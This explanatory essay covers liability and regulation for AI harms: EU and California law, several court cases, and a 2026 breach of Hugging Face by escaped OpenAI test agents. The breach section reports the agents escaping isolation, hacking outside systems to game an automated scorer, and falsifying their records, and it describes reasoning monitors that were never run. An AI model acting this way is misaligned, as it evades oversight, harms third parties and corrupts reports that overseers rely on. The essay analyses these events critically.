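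In the framework, a domesticated system has an owner and is under the owner's control, but a system may meet one condition without the other. Farrar's example of something close to a wolf is the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had lost control of them, but they were clearly OpenAI's. Somebody must also have started the agent that spread the rumours. If an owner exists but is hard to find, the law needs a better way to identify the owner rather than a new kind of legal person. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without a digital "collar" that identifies its owner, and that a shop could let some agents browse but not buy.

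True wolves would be harder to deal with. Weinstock expects some to emerge from long chains of subagents and others to be agents that someone set running and forgot. He told the Harvard Gazette that society might eventually offer such agents something like incorporation, with the ability to sue and appear in court, if they followed human rules. He compares this to the wolves that became dogs by behaving well enough at the edge of a village to get fed. An agent would have a reason to accept only if it needed something that people could withhold, such as computing power or a bank account. But even a wolf runs on somebody's computers, so a court that cannot find its owner may still be able to order its hosting company to shut it down.

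## How liability law assigns the cost of harm

A court may be able to shut down an agent whose owner nobody can find, but that does not compensate the people it has already harmed. Liability law determines when victims can make someone else pay for a harm, and what they must prove first. In 2019, Bryson and Theodorou expected the existing rules to be enough for AI. Since then, victims have sued under those rules, the EU has rewritten one set of rules and dropped another, and California has abolished a defence.

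### Three ways to sue

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI system to turn doctors' prescriptions into orders for its packing machine. The system misreads a prescription, and a customer, Omar, takes ten times the prescribed dose and is hospitalized. He could sue the pharmacy, which deployed the system, or the company that developed it.

In a negligence claim, Omar has to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that its carelessness caused his injury, and that he suffered a loss. The duty and the loss are easy to prove here, but carelessness is harder. Pharmacists have established practices for checking a dose, but there is no agreed standard for how many test prescriptions the software should pass, and the company holds the test results. To prove causation, Omar must show that proper care would have prevented this particular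 misreading. The developer may have replaced the model since, in which case nobody can rerun it to check.

Under strict product liability, the maker would have to pay, however careful it had been, if Omar proved that the product was defective and that the defect injured him. But one wrong dose does not prove a defect in software that everyone expects to make occasional mistakes, so a court has to decide what error rate is safe enough. Many American states also require the victim to show that the maker could have used a safer, practical design, which takes much of the same work as proving negligence. Lawyers have also long disagreed about whether software is a product at all.

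A victim can also sue someone for another person's wrong. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. A principal is also liable for much of what an agent does on the principal's behalf. If a human pharmacist had misread the dose, Omar would need to prove only that she was careless and was doing her job to hold her employer liable.

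Software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong that someone else could answer for. A court could treat the AI as the pharmacy's tool, but Omar would then again have to prove negligence. The court could instead ask whether a human who made the same mistake would have been careless, and make the pharmacy pay if so. Some legal scholars favour this approach, which would let Omar prove his case without knowing how the model works. The pharmacy might reply that it rents the system from an outside company, since clients are not usually liable for the mistakes of independent contractors.

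### How liability changes conduct

Liability is also meant to make preventing harm cheaper than causing it. Suppose an AI product has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million in harm, an average of $100,000 a year. A precaution that costs $40,000 a year and halves the chance saves $50,000, so it is worth taking. A firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take the precaution out of self-interest. If only half of such harms lead to payment, the precaution saves the firm $25,000, less than it costs, so the firm skips it and society is $10,000 a year worse off.

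| The firm's situation | Yearly cost of harm to the firm, without the precaution | With it | Does the firm spend the $40,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It pays for every harm | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| It pays for half of harms | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
| It pays for half, but courts double the award | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| It has only $3 million | $30,000 | $15,000 | No |
| It has insurance at a price that reflects the risk | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
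| It has insurance at a fixed price | $100,000 | $100,000 | No |

In this example, the precaution pays for itself only if at least 80 per cent of harms lead to payment. This condition is hard to meet for AI because some victims never learn that software was involved, others lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and others cannot prove their case. Larger awards can make up for the harms that go unpaid, which is one argument for the punitive damages that American courts sometimes add to compensation.

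American judges use a similar calculation to decide what counts as careless. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under this test, a firm that takes every precaution worth taking owes nothing, so negligence can give it a stronger reason for care than strict liability does. If a careless firm has to pay even for accidents the precaution would not have stopped, skipping the precaution saves it $40,000 but exposes it to an average of $100,000 in damages. Skipping is then profitable only if fewer than 40 per cent of harms lead to payment. But a victim has to know which precaution the firm skipped, and with AI that requirement may push the share below 40 per cent.

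Strict liability is better than negligence at removing products that do more harm than good. Even with the precaution, this product causes $50,000 of harm a year. If it earns $70,000 a year before the firm pays $40,000 for the precaution, a firm under strict liability would also have to pay for the harm, so it would lose $20,000 a year and withdraw the product. Under negligence, a firm that took the precaution would not have to pay for the harm. It would keep selling the product and make $30,000 a year, while its victims bore the $50,000.

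### Firms too poor to pay, and insurers who exclude AI

A firm with $3 million cannot lose more than that, so the worst outcomes cost it no more than moderately bad ones. In the example, the firm would need at least $8 million before the precaution saved it more than it cost, even if every victim won. Many companies that build AI agents are small, and a large company can put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets.

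Insurance can solve this problem if the insurer checks what the firm does and charges careful firms less. But a poor firm has little reason to buy insurance, since it would pay $100,000 a year to avoid an average loss of $30,000. Most countries require drivers to insure their cars for the same reason, but few have such a rule for AI.

Some insurers are instead trying to avoid AI risks. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In Europe, insurers are already pricing the new liability rules into their premiums and tightening their conditions, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

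Other companies sell cover for AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered some since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering chatbot errors in 2025. An insurer that specialises in AI can test a system before setting a price, which a general insurer may not know how to do. But if a firm's policy excludes the harm and the firm has bought no special cover, the victim can collect only from the firm's own assets.

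### A claim under the new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and keeps its principle of liability without fault. Suppose that in 2028 Klara, who lives in Leipzig, buys a new heating controller from an American company. The controller uses AI to learn when she is at home. While she is away during a cold week, it turns the heating off to save gas, and a pipe bursts and floods her flat.

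The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so it covers the AI as well as the hardware. Information is not a product, which could be a problem for people misled by a chatbot. A chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine is information, but it may also come from defective software, and courts will have to decide which matters. Free open-source software shared outside any business is also exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is liable for harm caused by its defects.

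Klara can sue the manufacturer. If the AI came from another company and made the controller defective, she can also sue that company. Because the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if neither exists, the company that stored and shipped the device. If she cannot identify any of them, the shop must name one of them or its own supplier within a month, or be liable itself. A company that puts its brand on someone else's product counts as a manufacturer, and so does one that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it. Each liable company can owe Klara the full amount, and the companies settle the shares among themselves, so she largely avoids the problem of many hands.

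She has to prove that the controller was defective, she suffered damage, and the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. A warning in the manual cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The European Parliament and Council added in an explanatory recital that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. Matthias had argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for such behaviour.

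Klara does not know why the heating went off, but the manufacturer may know. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the controller's logs and test results. The court can also require the company to present this evidence in an understandable form, and can restrict access to it to protect trade secrets. As Jones Day notes, the directive does not define "plausibility".

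The court must presume that the controller was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The controller breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. This includes lacking a log that the law requires.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must also presume the causal link. If technical complexity makes Klara's case excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosure, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the flood, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works, or even why its workings make her case hard to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions, but Sweden considers them a reversal of the burden of proof in practice.

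Klara can recover the cost of her ruined furniture and, if she had no backup, of restoring the family photographs on her flooded home computer. She cannot recover the price of the controller, or of a laptop she used only for work. If the cold had made her ill, the company would have to pay for that too, and for any medically recognised psychological harm.

Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive, and only human beings can claim. Ines could not use it to recover the $540 an agent spent on a hotel in the wrong Portland. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses an agent causes. Financial loss is probably the most common harm agents cause, so this is a large gap in the directive.

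### The manufacturer's defences

The American company is still liable for a defect that arises after the controller goes on sale if the cause is software, or a missing safety update, that remains within the company's control. It therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the controller was safe when sold and learned its faulty behaviour later, though that defence would work for a product the maker no longer controls, such as a kettle. The company also cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to Klara, but it may owe her less if she carelessly failed to install an update. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market.

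In AI cases, the most important defence lets a manufacturer escape liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available would not have revealed the defect. A developer might use Matthias's argument here, claiming that nobody could have discovered what its model would do in an unusual situation. Courts could reply that everyone knows such models behave unpredictably, and that the defect is the lack of a limit on what the model can do. On that view, Klara's controller was defective because nobody gave it a minimum temperature. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports this reply, but a recital only guides interpretation, and no court has decided the point.

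The answer may depend on the country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden also propose easing the burden of proof at a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties". The directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so companies may challenge the lower threshold in court.

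### When it applies, and where

The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which would have left a product that went on sale that day covered by neither the new directive nor the old one. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. A major software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as such a modification.

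Each country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. By about August, according to Reed Smith's count, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's Bundestag has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the week of the vote. The vote took place on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*).

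That makes at least four of the 27 countries, and perhaps more, since the Netherlands and Slovakia also expected to finish in the autumn. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Januschewsky, an Austrian about to release his own app, thinks this directive matters more to small software firms than the AI Act does.

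A victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its implementing law, its courts will have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the existing law's wording allows. A victim whose claim fails because of the delay may be able to sue the Austrian state.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who sue for negligence or other fault under national law, including those who sue a company that uses AI but did not develop it. Suppose an employer's hiring system ranks women lower, and the employer has never monitored the results as the AI Act requires. Without the directive, a rejected applicant would have to prove that this failure affected her ranking, which is very hard to do from outside the company.

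The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that the employer's fault influenced the AI's output. For the presumption to apply, the applicant would have had to prove the fault and show that the influence was reasonably likely and that the output caused her loss. The employer could have rebutted the presumption. The proposal was fairly modest, since she would still have had to prove fault, but it could have covered discrimination and financial loss, which the product directive leaves out.

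The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026, where Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said that people whose phone charger explodes "never call it innovative" and hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

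The AI Act may well prevent some harms, but it does little for people who have already suffered one. Fines under the Act go to public budgets, and the Act gives victims no right to compensation. A victim can use a breach of the Act as evidence, but still needs another law to sue under.

### What California ruled out

California has made a much smaller change. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code (Assembly Bill 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

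The law does not create a new right to sue or make anyone strictly liable. Omar would still have to prove his case against the pharmacy or the developer. Both could argue that they did not cause his injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The law also does not specify how to divide the cost among the developer, the user and a company that modified the system.

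A company can no longer defend itself by saying that its AI acted on its own, but it can still argue that it could not have foreseen what the AI would do, and a good lawyer will make that argument. This may partly restore the forbidden defence. Foresight is at least a better thing to argue about in court, because the judge can ask what the company tested and what it knew, questions the forbidden defence would have made irrelevant.

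### Four cases

Jake Moffatt won a case against Air Canada in 2024 under existing law. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. A tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. He could easily prove what the chatbot had told him because he had a screenshot. The ruling does not bind other courts.

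*Benavides v. Tesla* was much harder. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee alone and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot so that drivers could use it on roads it was not suited for, and had not warned them properly. Tesla had said it could not find important crash data, but the plaintiffs' expert recovered it from the car's computer.

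In August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. They could divide the fault between driver and company, whereas in the criminal case over Uber's test car only the safety driver was convicted. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's compensation payments at $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The total is nearly six times the compensation. As a deterrent, that would suit a company that paid for only about one in six of the harms it caused, though jurors may simply have wanted to punish Tesla.

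Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would bring the punitive damages to about $128 million. Business groups object that the verdict would require car makers to install features that are not standard in the industry.

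In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, and Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The next family to sue will have to argue both questions again.

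In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, alleges that Workday's software discriminates when it screens job applicants. Workday supplies the software but does not do the hiring. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. The court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Under this theory the agent is Workday, not its software, so the court did not have to decide the legal status of an AI system.

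In May 2025 the court provisionally let Mobley represent other applicants aged 40 or over across the country. He had only to meet a low bar for this step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). A joint claim also brings together the many decisions needed to reveal a bias.

Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants from rules that unintentionally harm older people. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree, although the court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017. The age claims were still pending in June, when the judge also let claims under California law go ahead, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). Workday had objected that California law did not cover applicants outside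 the state who sought jobs outside it. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### Was ordinary law enough?

These cases support Bryson and Theodorou's expectation in one important respect. Judges applied ideas much older than AI, such as the duty of care, the defective product and the delegated task, and no judge held a machine responsible.

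Ordinary law did less well at getting victims the evidence they needed. American courts let the parties demand documents from each other before trial, but the victims' lawyers in *Benavides* still needed an expert to recover the data. Many European courts traditionally give claimants much less access to a company's files. Better enforcement of the old rules would not have given a German claimant the right to see a manufacturer's logs, so the EU had to legislate on disclosure and presumptions to give people like Klara a realistic chance. Courts in the United Kingdom, where Bryson and Theodorou formed their view, can also order disclosure, which may be why they thought the existing law was sufficient.

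The law is also slow. Tesla was still appealing more than seven years after the crash in Key Largo. In that time, a developer may release several generations of a model, and a small developer may go out of business. All four defendants were established companies that the victims could easily identify, so the cases do not show what happens when an agent's owner is unknown or has no money. A new rule of evidence would not help much in those situations.

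Existing law is also unclear about harm that an AI system does before anyone sells it. A developer is not liable under the new European directive if it never put the system on the market or into service. Companies cannot claim under the directive at all, even if a developer's agent breaks into their servers during a test. Van Sparrentak therefore wants new liability rules to cover testing and development. Until legislators write such rules, victims must rely mainly on negligence and similar claims, which the suits against OpenAI over its agents may test.

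## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and who is being held to account

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was the agents' developer, deployer and user, and it publicly disclosed its involvement within days. The agents' owner is therefore known, and the difficulty is getting it to explain what its staff did and to bear the consequences.

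### What happened

OpenAI's August technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had intended to isolate them. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

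The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI had not realised that many of their tasks were impossible. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, but they gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to fool. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one called the intrusion "clearly unethical".

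Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents inside its network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and shared findings with Hugging Face, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. California later alleged in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its report, OpenAI gives more credit to its own alarm. Either way, OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week after the attack had ended.

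Like OpenAI, Anthropic had this problem. It said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI's records were detailed enough to reconstruct the attack almost hour by hour. They also contained several warnings from before it:

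- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and blocked the known weaknesses.
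- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages to each other were. It concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the breach using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour.

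OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the 27 June alert had counted as severe, this rule would have required a pause, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

### A review of the agents but not the staff

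Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. Each was so long that the three had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents in the transcripts had looked for ways to falsify their records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified passages.

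METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

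The review is limited more by its scope than by any lack of independence. It covered what the agents did in late June and July, but not the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The public therefore has an outside account of the agents' reasoning but only OpenAI's account of what its staff decided. That account refers to "on-call response staff" and "leaders" without naming anyone. The missing names don't matter for liability as Bryson sees it, because she places it with the company. But accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires a forum that can question OpenAI about its decisions to let the tests continue in June and to resume them in July, and METR was not in a position to do that.

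### Why Hugging Face matters even though it has not sued

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim. California's computer-crime law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for its losses, generally within three years, so the company still has time. It has not publicly explained why it hasn't sued. In the headline of its first disclosure of the breach, OpenAI (2026) said that the two companies had formed a partnership to address it. OpenAI is also Hugging Face's customer, and a trial could draw attention to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security.

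OpenAI and Hugging Face may have settled privately. If not, Hugging Face, the best-known victim, has not made OpenAI pay for the damage, so OpenAI has less financial reason to prevent another breach. Others have tried to hold OpenAI to account. By 6 December, no court had ruled on the claims in this table, and no regulator had announced a finding.

| Who acted | Legal basis | What they want | Latest state |
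| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifteen state attorneys general, August | Possible breaches of consumer-protection and data-privacy law | Preserved evidence, protection for whistleblowers, and a halt to the tests until OpenAI shows they are safe | Demand letter sent |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, 29 September | Computer-crime law, through California's Unfair Competition Law | An injunction | Lawsuit pending |
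| Federal Trade Commission, October | Consumer-protection law | Documents and testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigation open |
| European Commission, October | AI Act | Information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Assessing the replies |
| California, 16 November | Public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law | An injunction, an end to the danger, repayment of profits, and $2,500 per violation | Lawsuit pending |

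### A lawsuit from a bystander

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, does not own the computers that the agents hacked, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets anyone who has lost money through an unlawful business practice ask a court to stop it. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, provided that the spending served the association's existing mission and was separate from the cost of suing. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under this law, and LASST does not ask for any.

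LASST will probably find knowledge the hardest thing to prove, because the computer-crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, or causes it. LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents acted knowingly, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Some agents did write that the attack was probably unauthorised, but the law does not recognise an agent as having a mind, so a court may decide that what they wrote is not evidence of what OpenAI knew. Wilful blindness usually means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation, so an employee who looked at an alert and misjudged it was careless rather than wilfully blind.

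LASST also relies on a California law that bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but LASST must still prove knowledge. The law refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't apply because the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even a victory might achieve little. Part of the injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, which is already illegal, and an unintended escape might not violate that ban. Another part, against unfair business practices, is broader but vague. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios he hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI.

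### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers or obstructs a considerable part of the community. He does not have to show that the breach cost his office anything. Public nuisance is a centuries-old idea that lawyers continue to apply in new ways. For example, ten Californian cities and counties used it against three companies over lead paint, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million.

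According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It says agents reached other systems too, including those of the Wikimedia Foundation, a German website and Australian government sites (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Some agents allegedly saw employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees would probably never have found out unless OpenAI or the hacked organisation told them.

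OpenAI has conceded some of what California needs to prove. It says it switched off certain safeguards for the tests, did not run its reasoning monitors on them, and missed signals it should have acted on. It has not conceded the allegations that it knew the tests were dangerous to outsiders, broke its own policies, or put growth ahead of safety.

OpenAI can point out that the agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, which resembles Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines. Perhaps nobody predicted the exact route, but after May OpenAI had evidence that its agents would leave their test environment if they could. OpenAI may have a stronger argument against the nuisance claim. It says it has shut down the model that led the attack and strengthened its test environments, so it could argue that no danger remains for a court to end. California would have to show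 that the danger continues, which is one reason the 80 other incidents matter.

The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. This claim may be easier to prove, because a court can compare the company's statements with its records, and the state only has to show that the statements were likely to deceive people. The penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The fines would come to $200,000 if it counted each of 80 incidents once, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

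OpenAI has replied that California is singling it out over a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI has a point about fairness, since neither this suit nor LASST's names Anthropic. But the argument is weaker as a legal defence, because OpenAI should have foreseen a problem that every major developer has. Courts have also long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault for lacking radios that few other owners had installed.

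### Does the EU's AI Act cover a test?

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches, including whether they affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open in December or be delayed until January. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' breaches happened during tests, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to them. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

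Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this view, because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the attack, and OpenAI sells a version of it with more safeguards. The research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions either, but the Act defines these as deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

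OpenAI may also argue that it cannot be fined for what happened in July, because the Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. The Commission could reply that the duties predate this power, or rely on anything OpenAI failed to do after 2 August.

### Who gets to see the records

The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August asked first for evidence. They told the company to preserve every relevant document and protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in a later lawsuit, even though the letter is not a court order. The announcement misleadingly says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, which escaped its restrictions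 during internal tests.

California went further and served a subpoena on 30 September. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But METR found OpenAI "very forthcoming" and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. Both accounts could be accurate, because METR mainly wanted to know what the agents had done in one incident, while Bonta wants to know about all of them. If the complaint is right, OpenAI was still more open with METR, which it had invited and whose report it could redact, than with Bonta, who could take it to court.

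The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, is seeking similar material from both companies. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The inclusion of marketing suggests that the FTC may, like California, compare what the companies promised with what they did. The FTC would then not have to show that a break-in at another company injured consumers. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has not brought a case against either company.

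On 24 September Bonta and 24 other attorneys general, none of whom had signed the August letter, asked Congress for a more direct solution. Their letter, summarized alongside the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), proposes that the government lead investigations of AI incidents, with direct access to company records and a duty to publish what it finds. The United States already does this for some accidents. For example, a federal agency published the first report after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, whereas OpenAI itself wrote the equivalent report after the Hugging Face breach.

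## Regulators, and the political will to use them

Lawsuits and accident investigations begin after something has gone wrong. A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, by making a company show that its model is reasonably safe. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation works better than liability when a company could not afford to pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Liability works better when companies understand the risks much better than officials do. It is also usually cheaper, because courts act only after an accident.

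An advanced AI model that helped someone spread a disease could cause more damage than any developer can pay for, and people who suffer smaller harms often don't know that AI was involved. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which is why much of AI regulation consists of getting developers to share what they know.

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are often built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that a failure could harm health, safety or basic rights across much of the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also place other models in this category based on their capabilities.

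The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. For example, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves their model, and ten days to report a death.

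Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties, with powers that increase in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code.
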